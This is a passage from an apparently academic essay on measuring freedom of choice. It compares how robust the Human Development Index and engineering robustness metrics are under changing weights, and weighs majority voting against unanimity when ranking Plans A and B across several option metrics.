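|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 6.5% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 2 | 47.4% |
| The same index, divided more finely | 6 | 4.2% |
| The same index, divided more finely still | 10 | 1.5% |

The figure for human development comes from 10,875 of 15,576 comparisons. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, where the differences were small, only 4 of 45 comparisons were fully robust.

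The environmental figures resemble what happens to containment when we split futures. All three versions use the same data and give each country the same overall score, but the finer versions give countries more ways to be ahead on one component and behind on another. Robustness depends on how often the components disagree, not on how many there are. Foster and colleagues show that adding exact copies of a component changes nothing. If an index has two unrelated components, about half of all comparisons are fully robust. The components of the Human Development Index are strongly correlated, so they agree much more often.

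Critics had complained that the Human Development Index was largely redundant because each of its components ranked countries in much the same way as the whole index. Foster and colleagues accept that this correlation makes an index both robust and redundant, and they leave open how to balance robustness and redundancy.

In a later version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) connect these tests to freedom of choice. We can treat each menu as a country whose score on each component is the value of the menu's best option under one admissible preference. Arrow's probabilities provide one set of weights, while effective freedom requires agreement under all possible weights. This suggests a compromise in which the weights can vary by a limited amount. When every component of the Human Development Index keeps at least a quarter of the total weight, the share of robust comparisons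 rises from about 70% to about 92%.

We can use this method to test Plan A's lead of 5/7 to 4/7 under an equal prior. Suppose the probabilities can vary, but each future must keep at least some minimum probability. Plan A is certain to stay ahead only if that minimum is greater than 1/8. At exactly 1/8, the plans tie if all the spare probability goes to the confederation. An equal prior gives each future 1/7, so even a small departure from equality can put Plan B ahead.

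Choosing how far the weights may vary is a judgment, just like choosing which preferences to admit. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, state that their method assumes a consensus on the lowest and highest acceptable weights. They exclude extreme weights because giving all the weight to one component defeats the purpose of combining several. Even so, when they tested whether countries had improved between 1980 and 2013, more than two-thirds of the improvements did not hold when they changed the weights. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to report each year whether a civilization has gained or lost options.

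### Measures of robustness that disagree

Engineers who plan reservoirs and flood defences often face deep uncertainty, which means they can list plausible conditions but can't agree on how likely each one is. They want a plan that performs well across all these conditions, and they can measure this in many ways. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) compared ten such measures in *Robustness Metrics*.

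They used three cases: the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an invented river modelled on part of the Rhine. Two of the cases had two objectives each, which made five tests. In each test, they took every pair of plans and checked whether two metrics ranked the pair the same way.

| Metrics compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Invented river, damage | Invented river, casualties |
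|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result and largest regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Worst case and average result | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Mean with variance, and peakedness | 8% | 49% | 23% | 38% | 47% |

Regret is the gap between a plan's result and the best result any plan would have achieved in the same conditions. Peakedness describes how sharply a plan's results cluster.

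McPhail and colleagues explain much of the pattern by breaking each metric into three steps. The planner converts the results into a suitable form, such as regrets, selects which conditions to consider, and then combines the figures. Metrics that share the last step usually agree. Agreement also depends on the plans being compared. A plan that does better than another in all conditions will have the better worst case, best case and average, but it can still score worse on a measure of spread or shape.

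Some of the disagreements behind the low figures are ties rather than reversals. Many of the Adelaide plans had a reliability of zero in the worst conditions, so the worst-case metric ranked them equal while other metrics ranked one above another. The table counts this as a disagreement, but a planner could use a second metric to break the tie without contradicting the first. A more serious problem is that agreement varies widely from case to case. The worst-case and best-case metrics agreed on 95% of pairs for flood damage on the invented river but on only 49% for flooding at Lake Como, so a planner cannot learn from one problem how far to trust them on another.

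### Majority voting and unanimity

With so many metrics available, we could let the majority decide. We can try this on Plans A and B with six metrics, using figures already worked out. Of the two measures of variety, one uses a similarity of one half between the democracies, and the other gives each constitution a third of the weight of a broad type of society.

| Metric | Plan A | Plan B | Which leaves more |
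|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 5 | 4 | A |
| Heitzig and Potham's power, in bits | 2.3 | 2 | A |
| Turner and colleagues' power, averaged over goals | 5/6 | 4/5 | A |
| Expected value with an equal prior | 5/7 | 4/7 | A |
| Nehring and Puppe's total of attributes | 12 | 13 | B |
| Leinster and Cobbold's effective number | 3.5 | 4 | B |

Plan A wins by four metrics to two. But in this example the first four metrics depend only on how many futures a plan has, so they amount to one metric on four scales. If we count them as one, Plan B wins by two to one. A supporter of Plan B could also keep all four and count Leinster and Cobbold's measure once for each of the four values of q in the earlier table, which would give Plan B a majority of five to four.

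This is the problem of individuation again, with metrics in place of futures. Before we can count how many metrics agree, we have to decide when two metrics are the same. We could give similar metrics less weight, but then we would have to judge how similar they are.

Unanimity avoids this problem, since a copy of a metric always agrees with the original. Foster and colleagues show the same contrast for indices. If we list education twice in the Human Development Index and weight all four entries equally, education receives half the weight and some countries change rank. But a country that scores higher than another on education also scores higher on the copy, so the set of fully robust comparisons doesn't change.

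If every metric must agree, any single one can block a conclusion. The engineer who ranks menus by energy use could stop us from ranking two plans on which everyone else agreed. Even containment would fail if we admitted every metric in the literature. With equal shares, Leinster and Cobbold's measure can fall when a menu gains a copy of an option, and a measure with a negative weight for T falls when a menu gains the dictatorship. There are good reasons to admit only metrics that respect containment. But that is also a value judgment, because it would exclude people who think that the power to create a terrible future makes a menu worse.

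Unanimity can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, who study scientific models, call a result robust if it stays the same when the surrounding conditions change, and they ask what we learn from that. With options, that depends on what the metrics have in common. If we had used only the first four metrics in the table, Plan A would have won unanimously, but we would have learned nothing about whether futures should count equally, because all four metrics count them equally.

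Agreement between two metrics is more informative if they often disagree. In the tests by McPhail and colleagues, the average result and the largest regret ranked at least 89% of pairs of plans the same way, so a planner who has used one learns little from the other. For flooding at Lake Como, the worst-case and best-case metrics agreed on only about half the pairs, so she learns more when both favour the same plan.

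When there is no true amount of choice to discover, agreement can instead show that people don't need to settle a particular dispute before they act. If Plan B+ beats Plan B under any weights for constitutions and cultures, the traditionalist and the enthusiast can stop arguing about those weights. They may still need to argue about the list of futures, because all six metrics in the table use the same seven, and a future left out of that list is left out of every metric.
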